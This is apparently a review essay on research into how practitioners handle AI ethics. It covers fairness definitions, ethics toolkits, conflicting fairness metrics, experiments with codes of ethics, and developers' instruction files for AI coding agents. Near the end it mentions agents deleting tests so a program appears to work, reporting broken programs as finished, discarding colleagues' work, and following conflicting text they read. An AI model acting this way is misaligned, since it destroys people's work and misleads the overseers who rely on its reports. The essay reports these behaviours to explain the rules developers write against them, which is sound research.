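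Boufaied and colleagues found that these definitions were not confined to particular roles, levels of seniority or regions. Some AI researchers, for example, focused on data and others on the model. Job titles may therefore be a poor guide to what practitioners mean by fairness. Some participants initially had no settled definition. One said that a model was fair if its accuracy exceeded 80%, and gave more relevant answers only after the interviewer explained what fairness meant.

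Practitioners may have few chances to discover how other professions' ethical decisions differ from their own. For *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and discussed the results with four experts. About 30% of the survey respondents never worked with experts from fields such as law or ethics on AI projects. The researchers argue that newer roles, such as data scientist and AI ethicist, bring different values to a team. But they interviewed no ethicists and surveyed only about seven data scientists, so the study can't show whether people in these roles hold different values.

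### What such small samples can support

Interviews with 11 or 14 people can show that a way of thinking exists and how it leads to a decision. One person like N and one like E are enough to prove that people fighting trafficking can treat the same data as a danger or as a clue, but they can't show how many survivor-support workers think like N.

Small samples can also miss some views entirely. If 10% of practitioners held a particular view, there would be a 23% chance that none of 14 randomly chosen people held it, and a 31% chance with 11 people. If Boufaied and colleagues had chosen their 26 participants at random, the twelve who defined fairness through data would still suggest a true share of anywhere from about 29% to 65%. None of these studies used random samples, and researchers found many participants through personal contacts, referrals or open calls.

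Qualitative researchers often stop interviewing when more interviews no longer add new ideas. Rani and colleagues concluded they had reached this point after seven interviews, but Boufaied and colleagues' 26th participant still raised a new challenge.

### Personal values, training and job duties

These professional differences could come from personal values, training or the duties of a job. Someone who acts on a duty may personally prefer another outcome. H had long been involved in charitable work but said that, in business, revenue had to come first.

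Research on product managers provides larger-scale evidence that people separate their own views from their role. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 25 people in product management and a survey of 303. Earlier research had found that engineers and ethics specialists regard product managers as the people who decide. But the product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders set, rather than as having independent ethical authority. An engineer could therefore leave a concern to the product manager, who assumes leadership has already dealt with it.

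Training matters too. Participant F had worked for charities before gaining more technical expertise, and said of that time, "you didn't know what you didn't know". F could have cared just as much about survivors' privacy then without recognizing the risks.

These causes are hard to separate because people choose their training and jobs partly according to their values. N, who had worked in survivor services, may have chosen that work out of a strong concern for victims' safety. In Rani and colleagues' study, practitioners said that their personal values guided their decisions but that organisations could override them.

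A better test would keep the person and the question the same and change only the role. One of Roberts and Zarrin's dilemmas comes close, but it changes the question along with the role. In it, a purchasing agent has started to favour suppliers with lower emissions, which raises a customer's costs. Participants respond first as employees handling the customer's complaint, then as executives choosing a default setting, and finally as global citizens saying who should promote sustainability in AI.

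Researchers could instead ask participants to say, in each of the three roles, whether the sustainability setting should be on by default. If people said no as employees and yes as citizens, their duties would explain the difference. To test the effect of knowledge, researchers could explain the environmental consequences to half the participants beforehand.

The answer affects what a guideline should include. If developers of the scheduling agent don't realize that rewarding irregular hours can penalize parents, an example would help. If they realize it but think fairness is the customer's responsibility, the guideline should name someone at the provider who has both the duty and the authority to act.

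Neither remedy would settle a disagreement like the one between E and K, who both understood the risks of using personal data. A guideline for them would have to state when investigators may identify individuals, and at least one of them would probably disagree with it.

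## What ethics toolkits assume about their users and how they are used

Toolkits are supposed to help with the details that guidelines leave readers to work out. But toolkit writers have to guess who will use a toolkit, what those users already know, and what they have the power to change.

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) examines the assumptions that 27 AI ethics toolkits make about their users. It concludes that most of them set out technical work for individual technical staff, even when they call for many other people to take part. Researchers who watched practitioners use fairness toolkits found that even the technical staff often lacked the necessary knowledge.

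### Choosing and reading 27 toolkits

The researchers searched for toolkits in May and June 2021 by following references in earlier research and by googling phrases such as "AI ethics toolkit", as a practitioner might. They found 57 candidates and dropped 30, including some that were meant for classrooms, gave no specific guidance, or showed little sign of use. They wanted variety, so they were less likely to keep a toolkit that resembled one they already had. Their counts describe only the toolkits in this collection.

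Eleven of the toolkits in the collection include open-source code, and others are worksheets, decks of cards or policy guides. Technology companies wrote or co-wrote 16 of the toolkits.

The three researchers first recorded each toolkit's source, audience and goals. For the main analysis, each read a third of the toolkits closely and collected passages about ethics, users, the work involved and the workplace. They then sorted these passages into themes together. Only one person chose the passages from each toolkit, and someone else might have chosen differently. The researchers also acknowledge that they looked for gaps between what companies say about ethics and what they do because they already knew of such gaps.

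### Who the toolkits are for

Developers and data scientists were the most common audiences, with six toolkits each, followed by designers with five. Only one toolkit was for community groups.

Toolkits present ethics as different kinds of work for different audiences. Those for engineers mostly treat it as running tests and meeting specifications. Deon, for example, is a program that generates an ethics checklist for a data science project. Toolkits for executives treat ethics as a matter of risk and opportunity. A guide from the company integrate.ai is meant to show business leaders "why fairness and transparency are good for business". At the bank, a data scientist with an engineering toolkit might look for unequal error rates, while the head of lending, having read about reputational risk, might look for decisions that could embarrass the bank. Toolkits can therefore reinforce existing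 differences in which ethical problems each profession recognizes.

Many of the toolkits tell their readers to involve people outside the technical team. Microsoft's Harms Modeling, an exercise for anticipating the damage a product could do, lists "marginalized populations" among the people to consider. But the collaborators it recommends are developers, designers, business decision-makers and others who build the technology. The Ethics & Algorithms Toolkit, written for governments, calls for community engagement that is "power-aware" but doesn't explain how to do this. Wong and colleagues found that toolkits throughout the collection recommended wide participation but gave detailed help only with technical tasks.

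Suppose the bank's data scientist reads that the team should consult rejected applicants. Somebody has to find these people, get permission to contact them, pay them for their time, and decide what happens if they object to the whole system. A data scientist has probably never done any of this. If the toolkit includes 20 lines of code for calculating error rates and one sentence about consultation, the team will probably calculate the error rates and skip the consultation.

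Most of the toolkits also seem to assume that a person who notices a problem will be able to change the product. The design company IDEO's AI Ethics Cards encourage everyone on a team to call for a pause if a feature doesn't feel "human-centered", but they don't help someone whose manager ignores the call. Only the Design Ethically toolkit, by the technology worker Kat Zhou, included resources for organizing with colleagues to gain more influence. The Algorithmic Equity Toolkit instead gives community groups questions to ask officials and software suppliers.

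It is reasonable to write software for data scientists, even if campaigners can't use it. The mismatch matters when a toolkit's documentation says that fairness depends on other people's participation but leaves the data scientist to arrange it. Wong and colleagues analysed documents and didn't observe anyone using the toolkits, so their study can't show whether better instructions would lead to more consultation.

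### What has changed since 2021

Some toolkits now cover more than technical work. Wong and colleagues note that Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit that Microsoft started, has since added explanations of ideas from social science. One is construct validity, or whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to. For example, a bank that measures creditworthiness by past borrowing may mistake people who have never had a loan for people who can't repay one.

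In *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook*, Smith, Deng and colleagues (2025) go further in acknowledging that their readers may disagree. They assume that people hold different values and can reasonably reach different conclusions. They list their own principles, such as avoiding unfair bias, but leave readers to decide what justice and harm mean. They also advise each project to choose a group of people to examine its decisions. The playbook covers systems that generate text, images and video, and draws on more than 100 publications and a brainstorming session with 18 experts.

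The intended audience has changed less. The playbook is for machine learning researchers, engineers and other practitioners, and it assumes that they have considerable influence over the social effects of their work. There are exceptions, such as *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (2025), which draws on expertise from several sectors.

Leaving ethical judgements to the reader is a reasonable response to disagreement, but it requires more of the reader than a rule would. Someone who has to choose a definition of fairness needs to know the options and how they differ.

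### Watching people use a fairness toolkit

Fairness toolkits are mostly software libraries. They contain metrics, which measure differences between groups, and mitigation methods, which change the data, the model or its outputs to reduce those differences. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners try two of the best-known toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360). All 11 had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before.

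Before the interview, the participants built a model to help teachers decide which students needed extra tutoring. Their data covered about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools and included the students' grades and their parents' jobs. The participants then spent about half an hour exploring the toolkits and tried to use one on their model, explaining their thoughts aloud.

Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex or address. None of the seven considered that other features might be proxies that carry much the same information. (The paper's two lists of participants differ by one person, probably because of a numbering mistake.)

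Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness, and it can fail even when nobody intends to discriminate. Suppose the bank's data include career breaks. Men's breaks often follow a dismissal and predict missed payments, while women's more often follow the birth of a child and don't predict them. A model trained with data on applicants' sex could learn this difference. Without that data, the model will treat all breaks alike and give women lower scores for something that doesn't make them riskier. If the bank also deletes applicants' sex from its records, nobody will be able to measure the effect on women.

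The toolkits also influenced what participants built. Seven had designed models to predict a number, such as a student's final grade. Five of them switched to a yes-or-no prediction when they saw that the toolkits supported it better. This can make a model less useful to teachers, because a yes-or-no answer only sorts students into two groups, without showing who needs the most help as a predicted grade would. Only two participants objected to changing the problem to suit the toolkit.

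Most participants then copied code from the toolkits' tutorials. Only one tried to think through the implications of choosing a metric or sensitive feature. Copying example code is common and usually harmless, but someone who copies a loan example for a tutoring system also copies somebody's decisions about which groups to compare and what counts as equal.

The participants had half an hour with unfamiliar software and an interview to finish, which is a harsh test. But some said they would also look for a quick solution at work, where time is short. In a separate online survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of the 24 people who answered a question about this agreed.

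### Running every metric

In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues compared beginners with people who had used fairness toolkits before. They interviewed 30 practitioners in 2022. All 30 worked on a model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. The ten beginners then had a tutorial on Fairlearn or AIF360 and did a similar task about who would use medical services heavily.

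On the first task, the beginners didn't think on their own about whether the model's outputs might be unfair. After the tutorial, they discussed this possibility, compared fairness metrics with each other and with accuracy, and considered ways to reduce unfairness. A toolkit can therefore help people recognize a problem they hadn't thought to look for.

The improvement may not be due to the toolkit, though. By the second task, the beginners had also spent a long time answering an interviewer's questions about harm. One said the discussion had changed their perspective more than the toolkit had. A control group that had the discussion without the tutorial would have helped separate the two effects.

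Some participants also took the toolkits at face value. They ran every available metric without considering what each meant or whether it suited the case, then accepted a model if certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values. Six of the ten beginners did this, compared with four of the nine people with more experience and two of the 11 with the most. The trend makes sense, but the numbers are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the beginners and the most experienced group would occur about 8% of the time.

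How people had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Ten participants had discussed it with researchers or in interdisciplinary teams, and all ten chose metrics to suit the case. Half of those who had learned about metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without reflecting on its meaning. This could be because discussion teaches people to think about metrics, or because thoughtful people seek out such discussions.

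### One loan system and two verdicts

Fairness metrics can contradict each other, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS. Running every metric on the bank's loan system may therefore produce conflicting results, even though more tests should catch more problems. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 48 | 24 |
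| Would not repay but get a loan | 8 | 7 |
| All approved applicants | 56 | 31 |

One analyst checks whether people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, a metric called equal opportunity. The system approves 48 of 60 such people in group A and 24 of 30 in group B, or 80% of each, so the analyst reports that the system is fair.

A colleague with the same toolkit and data compares overall approval rates, a metric called demographic parity. The system approves 56% of group A and 31% of group B, so B's approval rate is 55% of A's (31 / 56). The US guidelines on hiring tests treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of possible discrimination. Audit-AI, one of the toolkits in the 2021 collection, is based on these guidelines. If the colleague borrows the 80% threshold, the system falls well below it.

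Both analysts calculated correctly. Their verdicts differ because 60% of group A would repay, compared with 30% of group B. If the bank approves the same share of reliable borrowers in each group, it will approve fewer people in the group with fewer reliable borrowers.

The bank could satisfy the colleague by approving 45 people in group B instead of 31, which would bring the group's approval rate to 80% of A's. But only six of the rejected applicants in group B would repay, so at least eight of the 14 new borrowers would not. The bank would lose money, and those borrowers might end up with debts and damaged credit records.

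A third metric, similar to the one that the makers of COMPAS relied on, makes matters worse. It requires equal shares of approved applicants to repay in both groups. That share is:

share of approved applicants who repay = (share of reliable borrowers approved × share of applicants who would repay) / overall approval rate

For group A, this is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.56, or 86%. For group B, it is 0.8 × 0.3 / 0.31, or 77%. Suppose the bank equalizes both the share of reliable borrowers it approves and the overall approval rate. Only the 0.6 and 0.3 in the formula still differ, so the share of approved borrowers who repay must be twice as high in group A. No lending system that approves any reliable borrowers can pass all three tests while the groups' repayment rates differ.

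This is a problem for any toolkit that gives a single overall verdict. Aequitas, a University of Chicago toolkit that Wong and colleagues examined, rates a model as fair if all the fairness metrics are fair, according to its documentation. If a user included these three, the loan system would fail however the bank adjusted it. A person who runs every metric without understanding them will get a mixture of passes and failures and have no basis for deciding which ones matter.

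The table includes information the bank wouldn't have in practice. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't know that six of the rejected applicants in group B would have repaid. To calculate equal opportunity, it has to estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid. Demographic parity compares only approval rates, which require no such estimate, and an analyst might choose it for that reason alone.

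### Disagreements about values and gaps in knowledge

The two analysts may disagree because they mean different things by fairness. The first may think the bank owes a loan to anyone who would repay it, whichever group they belong to. The second may think that fewer people in group B can repay because employers and banks have treated them badly, and that the bank should not pass this disadvantage on. A better tutorial would not remove this disagreement. If anything, it would help the analysts state it more clearly.

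But each analyst may have copied a metric from a different example, in which case they don't disagree about values, even though their reports look exactly as they would if they did. We can find out by explaining both metrics to each analyst and asking whether they want to change their answer. Analysts who keep their original metric and can defend it have probably made a choice based on values, unlike those who say they didn't know there was another one.

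Neither study ran such a test, but most of the mistakes they describe seem to come from gaps in knowledge. The participants in the tutoring study who removed sex from the data wanted a fair model and thought this would produce one. The idea of proxies hadn't occurred to them. Several participants also said they would want to consult specialists in law or education, which people who don't care about fairness would be unlikely to suggest. Some of the people Balayn and colleagues interviewed were aware of harms but did nothing about them because they didn't know how.

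Some people would remove sex from the data even if they understood that other variables can act as proxies for it. They may think that a bank has no business considering an applicant's sex, even if ignoring it leads to more unequal results. So someone who removes it may not know about proxies, or may object on principle to using sex.

Mitigation methods can provoke objections that training won't remove. One participant in the 2023 study understood methods that change some of a model's outputs after it has made its predictions, but worried that the public would see them as adding bias. The documentation can't settle whether it is acceptable to change some people's results to make the groups more equal, because that is a question about values.

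However, both studies probably understate the role of values. Everyone in the 2022 study had already dealt with fairness problems at work. Participants in the 2023 study were unpaid and typically took part to learn about algorithmic harm or to help research. People who consider fairness unimportant would rarely volunteer two hours for such a study. The studies show that people who care about fairness can misuse a toolkit because they lack knowledge, but they don't show how many others never open one because they don't care. They also don't rule out time pressure, which is more a matter for employers than for toolkit authors.

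### Evidence that adoption has grown

These observations date from 2022 or earlier, and practice seems to have changed since. In their 2026 review of research on industry, Deng and colleagues found that practitioners in earlier studies often hadn't tested their systems for fairness. Those who had usually did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. In studies published from 2023 onwards, many practitioners described established procedures for fairness testing. The reviewers conclude that the use of policies, processes and tools for responsible AI has steadily increased.

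For one of the cited studies, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they reported that people were taking AI ethics more seriously than before. The repeat interviews are especially useful because in most of the other comparisons, researchers spoke to different people at different times, so a change in who took part could look like a change in practice. For example, one of the newer studies that reported dedicated fairness testing was about practitioners who specialize in fairness and would be expected to test for it.

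The review also doesn't provide a rate of adoption, because the studies didn't select companies to represent the industry. The growing number of specialist jobs and formal procedures is good evidence that large companies do more of this work than they did in 2019, but it doesn't show whether 10% or 60% of teams use a fairness toolkit.

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, studied why people use these toolkits. They surveyed 181 people in 15 countries, mostly in software jobs, and gave priority to those familiar with fairness toolkits. Respondents reported how often they used the toolkits and rated statements on topics such as how useful and easy to use they found them, what their colleagues thought, and how much support they had.

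Expected usefulness was the best predictor of whether people intended to use a fairness toolkit, followed by habit. Habit was the best predictor of how often they used one. Support from their organization and other people's opinions had no statistically significant effect on either intention or use.

Employers may still matter, because people who never try a toolkit for lack of support would not be familiar with one and would be less likely to be in the sample. Habit is a weak explanation of frequent use, since people who do something often will naturally call it a habit. The review by Deng and colleagues cites Voria and colleagues as finding that fairness testing had become habitual for some developers, especially where their organizations supported it. If the reviewers mean this survey, they have misread it, because support made no significant difference.

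We can't learn much about values from the survey either. Voria and colleagues define expected usefulness as a belief that using a toolkit improves one's performance at work, but they interpret it as a belief that the toolkits reduce bias. An employee might expect a toolkit to improve their performance because it helps to prevent discrimination, or because it produces a chart that satisfies the compliance department. The researchers didn't ask how much respondents valued fairness.

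More use also does not necessarily mean better use, since a person who runs every metric each week without understanding any of them would count as a regular user in this survey. Misconceptions persist. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (Balayn and Gadiraju, 2025) still found no common standard in developers' concerns about harm or in how they dealt with it.

### When adapting a toolkit serves its purpose

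Practitioners don't always use guidance as written. Madaio, Chen and colleagues, in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, studied how practitioners might tailor a general AI fairness checklist to their own circumstances. They point out that such resources, written to suit many uses, may be too general to help with any one of them. In the 2022 survey, 19 respondents said they would rather build or extend their own fairness tools than use a ready-made one. The *Playbook* encourages readers to focus on the parts relevant to their project.

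Adapting a toolkit can be what its authors wanted. Suppose a checklist tells banks to compare approval rates by race and gender. A lender in India that adds caste follows the checklist's purpose more closely than one that leaves it unchanged. A useful test of an adaptation is whether it could still detect the kind of problem the original was meant to detect.

Other changes defeat the checklist's purpose. If a team drops the comparison because the bank doesn't record applicants' race, it may have a good legal reason, but the checklist can no longer reveal racial discrimination. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% so that the system passes makes the test a formality.

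The hardest case is a team that replaces one defensible metric with another. Suppose the bank's checklist calls for demographic parity, and the team finds that group B's approval rate is only 55% of group A's. The team then switches to equal opportunity, and the system passes. It may have switched because it realized that demographic parity would push the bank into lending to people who can't repay, or just because it wanted to launch.

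The order of events helps to distinguish the two. If the team chooses its metric and writes down its reasons before seeing any results, it can't pick whichever metric gives the best answer. Someone outside the team who doesn't depend on the launch could also approve any later change. Smith and colleagues advise practitioners to record why they made each decision and why they rejected the alternatives. The record helps only if they write it at the time, because a respectable reason is easy to find afterwards.

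Whether someone is misusing a toolkit also depends on what it was designed to do. Google's What-If Tool states that there is no single right definition of fairness and that people should choose one, so changing the metric is part of the intended use. Audit-AI, by contrast, was designed to help users meet US rules on hiring. An employer that relaxes its threshold is no longer checking what those rules require. A bank that adopts the threshold unchanged might also be misusing the toolkit, because a rule for hiring may not suit lending.

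Sometimes people adapt the problem to the toolkit, as five participants in the tutoring study did. The bank might do the same by replacing an estimate of each applicant's risk with a yes or no, because the toolkit handles that better. It could then run all the recommended tests, but it would lose the option of offering a smaller loan to someone who narrowly missed the cut-off. A smaller loan might have been the fairest solution for some applicants in group B.

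## Whether written ethics guidance changes what software developers do

Most AI ethics guidance is only text, unlike a toolkit, which developers can run. Hagendorff argued from theory that such text rarely affects decisions. The best-known experiment on the question, from 2018, tested a code of ethics written for computing in general, not for AI.

### An experiment with students and professional developers

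*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body for people who work in computing.

Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them to read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code. These participants saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another browser tab. The other 90 read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

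Everyone then considered the same 11 dilemmas, and for each one either chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One was whether to copy data to a personal hard drive to continue working at home or to stay late at the office. Another resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made cars pollute less when it detected an inspection.

Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, for students or professionals. In the emissions dilemma, 33% of the people who saw the code (26 of 78) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 31% of those who did not see it (28 of 90).

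### Why the code might still have an effect

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For the emissions dilemma, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 12-point reduction in willingness to cheat to a 16-point increase. A 12-point reduction would be well worth the effort of handing out a document.

The sample of professionals was also too small to detect modest differences reliably. It included 49 people who saw the code and 56 who did not. If half of the control group would choose a certain action, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 26 percentage points or more. They would have about a 17% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and would need roughly 390 people in each group to detect it reliably. They also corrected for testing 11 dilemmas, which makes small effects even harder to detect.

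That correction was sensible. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same action, compared with 50% of those who didn't. But with 22 comparisons (11 for each type of participant), chance alone would produce at least one gap this unlikely about 40% of the time.

The control group also received some ethical guidance, since the researchers told them that their new employer had strong ethical standards. The comparison therefore measures only what the code adds to that message. Some of the control group may have known the code already, because 63 of the 168 participants knew that the ACM had one.

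We also don't know how carefully people read the code. The researchers tracked the students' use of the website, but not the professionals'. Excluding the two students who had barely looked at the material made no difference to the results. Even careful readers had only just encountered the code, in a questionnaire about a fictional company, which is quite different from discussing it with colleagues for several years.

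Many participants may have agreed with the code of ethics before they saw it. In the hard drive dilemma, 147 of the 168 chose to stay at the office, which left little room for the code to improve the answers. Prior agreement can't explain the emissions result, though, because 54 people were willing to write the cheating software.

The choices were also hypothetical, so a participant could refuse to cheat without annoying a manager or losing a job. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers objected to management but did not go to the authorities. The engineers already knew about the problem, so they did not need a code to help them recognize it.

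A more encouraging but weaker result is that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards were willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that news stories might influence developers more effectively than codes do. However, the researchers did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

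In *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, Kluge Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) cite the null result when arguing that guidelines are not enough and that the AI industry needs more regulation. There may be good reasons for regulation, but this experiment is not a strong one, because it could easily have missed a 10-point effect. McNamara and colleagues themselves cite six earlier studies, mostly from business, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

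In a later, larger experiment, Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues (*Codes of ethics in IT*, 2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to a control group or to a multimedia presentation of the ACM code. They again found no evidence that the code changed people's answers to ethical dilemmas or to questions about their own morality. If the groups were about equal in size, the researchers could reliably detect a gap of about 18 percentage points on a question that split the control group evenly.

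Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that briefly showing people this code has a large effect on their stated decisions, though a small effect remains possible. The 2025 study describes its presentation as passive and recommends testing more active ways of teaching a code.

### Requiring developers to use an ethics method

*Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) is a small Finnish study of five teams, each with four or five undergraduate developers, who spent ten weeks designing prototypes of futuristic products. Their course required them to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through an ethical problem and justifying a decision. The method doesn't prescribe any values, so users apply their own.

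The teams disliked the guidance. One called it a burden that they remembered only after they had designed something. Another said it felt forced because they "didn't have that many ethical issues". The teams cared more about building a workable product, finishing on time and competing with each other.

But the requirement still got the students talking about ethics. One team considered how somebody could misuse its product, a kind of vehicle, and decided to register the owner biometrically so that nobody else could use it. Another discussed whether AI would eliminate entire professions. The teams also had to record what they decided and why. Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that the mere presence of an ethics method made the students more responsible, even though they did not want to use it.

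This conclusion is plausible, but the study had no control group. Teams with no ethics method might have worried about theft anyway. The researchers say they don't know whether a different method would have worked just as well, and the nine steps may not have mattered much. One team said it gained much more from ordinary conversations about ethics, then had to force the results into the method to satisfy the requirement.

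More responsibility also did not always lead to a better decision. Biometric registration makes theft less useful, but it requires collecting sensitive data about the owner. When the researchers asked who would be accountable for harm, some teams named the user or said the product was only a prototype.

An earlier paper on the same five projects, *Ethically Aligned Design* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019), distinguishes normative commitment, or feeling obliged to do something, from affective commitment, or wanting to do it. The students had only normative commitment. Both papers predict that the benefits would end when the outside pressure did. This seems likely, since no team wanted to continue with the method, but the researchers did not follow the students into later projects.

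The papers also argue that students are a reasonable substitute for professionals, because earlier studies of software engineering found only minor differences between them. That is doubtful for ethical questions, since 40% of the professionals in the ACM experiment were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 19% of the students.

*AI ethics unwrapped* provides some similar evidence from professional AI developers. It describes workshops in Germany where developers designed tools for hypothetical situations. Ethics strongly influenced their designs, and they added technical features to benefit users and other people affected. The workshops drew on a design method that puts human values first, so they can show that developers are able to use ethical principles when given time to do so, but not what those developers do on an ordinary working day.

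### Telling programmers that bias is their responsibility

A newer experiment, *‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024), tested messages about who should deal with bias. It randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two short texts, both claiming to report the views of leading experts. In one, the experts agreed that programmers should concentrate on technical work and leave bias to specialists, governments and managers. In the other, they agreed that programmers share responsibility for preventing bias.

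The programmers then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" from 1 to 7. Those who had read that they were responsible averaged 5.36, compared with 4.72 for the rest.

The difference came from the half of the programmers who were less favourable to equality between social groups. They averaged 5.02 after the text that assigned responsibility and 3.71 after the other. The more egalitarian half averaged 5.70 and 5.61, which was not a significant difference.

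This is the most direct experimental evidence that values affect how people receive a written message. But the people who responded to the message were those who shared its values least. The egalitarian programmers intended to correct bias whichever text they read. If most participants in the two ACM experiments already agreed with the code, that could help explain why it had so little effect.

The experiment had no third group that read neither text, so it is unclear whether the responsibility text encouraged people or the other text gave them permission not to care. This matters because the alternative to a published guideline is usually no message, and seldom a statement from experts that bias is somebody else's problem.

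Participants could also guess which answers the researchers wanted, since they rated their intentions just after reading that programmers should, or shouldn't, have such intentions. The researchers measured attitudes to equality after participants had read the texts, which may have influenced those answers too. They split the programmers into two halves at 2.5 on a scale where 7 is the least egalitarian, so some of the "less egalitarian" programmers still favoured equality.

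Studying actual work would avoid some of these problems. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task with insecure AI assistance to study the effects of security prompts, warnings and written guidelines. Researchers can inspect the finished code from such a task, and experiments on fairness could use the same approach.

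### How researchers found ethics in 40,079 files

Developers now write guidance as well as receive it. Gao and colleagues studied configuration files that contain instructions for AI coding agents. Some apply to a whole project, while others cover a single task, such as reviewing code. The files come from public GitHub projects with at least two contributors and recent activity.

The researchers defined ethics using the eight AI ethics principles that the Australian government published in 2019. They divided the files into 229,816 sections and had two AI models check whether each section concerned any of the principles and quote the relevant words. A file counted as ethics-related if either model flagged any part of it.

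Three of the researchers also classified 1,055 files by hand. They used 93 to improve the instructions to the models and kept the other 962 for testing. With an early version of the instructions, which only defined the principles, the models flagged about 13% of the files and, by the researchers' estimate, missed roughly two-thirds of the relevant ones. The researchers added examples of borderline cases, and the share flagged eventually rose to 39.4%.

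After these changes, an estimated 85% of the flagged files were relevant, and the models found an estimated 89% of all relevant files. The wrongly flagged files and the missed files nearly cancel out. If both estimates are right, the true share is about 38% (39.4% × 0.85 / 0.89).

The models seem to have applied the researchers' definition well, but the jump from 13% to 39% shows how much the result depends on borderline cases. The definition is also broad enough to include a rule against deleting tests to make a program appear to work.

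The table shows how often each principle appeared in the files, and the most common type of instruction in a smaller sample that the researchers read closely.

| Principle | Share of files | Most common type of instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before acting |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain actions, decisions and consequences |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and other sensitive data from leaking |
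| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid causing damage while working |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Support different languages and regions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Let people remain the authors of their work |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people challenge the agent's decisions |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Avoid burdening the project's community |

The figures for the rarest principles are less reliable. For example, when the models assigned a section to human-centred values, they were right only about 71% of the time.

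In the smaller sample, 57% of the instructions mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while 20% mentioned end users or society. The researchers read a random sample of 93 fairness-related files and found none that concerned discrimination, so probably no more than about 3% of all such files do.

### What the files reveal about developers' priorities

The purpose of these files probably explains more of the pattern than any tendency among developers to value accountability far more than fairness, or themselves more than the public. Surveys of practitioners' stated priorities give mixed results on how much they value fairness, but the files may not be a reliable guide to their revealed priorities either.

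A team that uses a coding agent to maintain a bank's loan system will write rules against deleting a colleague's work, publishing a password or reporting a broken program as finished, because the agent is likely to do these things while it works. The team may check approval rates for different groups in a separate test of the lending model. An agent fixing a button on the website doesn't need instructions about that test.

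The files contain some support for this explanation. Developers often seem to have written rules after a bad experience. One file blocks a command that discards changes because the command had "caused work loss multiple times". Accountability also appears more often in files that define commands for particular tasks (44.5%) than in files that give general background on a project (17.0%). Differences in file length, or between the projects that use each type, may explain part of that gap.

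The people mentioned in the instructions also vary by subject. End users appear in 63% of the fairness sample because they are the ones who use accessible screens and translated text. They rarely appear in instructions about asking permission, which concern the person working with the agent. Developers can also reuse task files from a public registry, and a copied file is weak evidence of anyone's values.

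The purpose of agent files doesn't explain every omission. A project that makes hiring or lending software could reasonably tell its agent not to add variables that stand in for race, but the sample contained no rule of this kind. Most software on GitHub doesn't make such decisions, so to find out whether developers had overlooked the issue, researchers would need to select projects where discrimination is a real risk and search their tests and documentation as well as their agent files.

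Developers disagree most clearly about crediting AI for its work. In six of the 15 sampled files that covered this, developers told the agent to remove signs of AI involvement, although many open-source projects require contributors to disclose it. Some may want to hide their use of AI, while others may just find the labels untidy. The researchers did not check whether the six projects had disclosure rules.

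Accountability also has a narrow meaning in the files. Of 95 sampled files on the subject, 57 required approval before the agent acted, but only 15 required a person to review its output. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent adding a feature may also decide how long to keep users' data, or whether a screen works for blind people. If a developer approves the whole change at once, perhaps nobody made those decisions deliberately.

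### Whether agents follow the instructions

Gao and colleagues studied what developers wrote, but did not test whether any agent obeyed it. An agent may misunderstand an instruction, or follow conflicting text that it reads while working. Developers can enforce some rules with software, for example by blocking the agent from opening a file that contains passwords. But only 1.4% of the ethics-related files were of types that can impose such limits. The true figure may be higher, because the models could have missed ethical constraints written as code. Cheong and colleagues recommend combining written instructions with checks, and list how to translate ethical principles into verifiable limits as an open research question.

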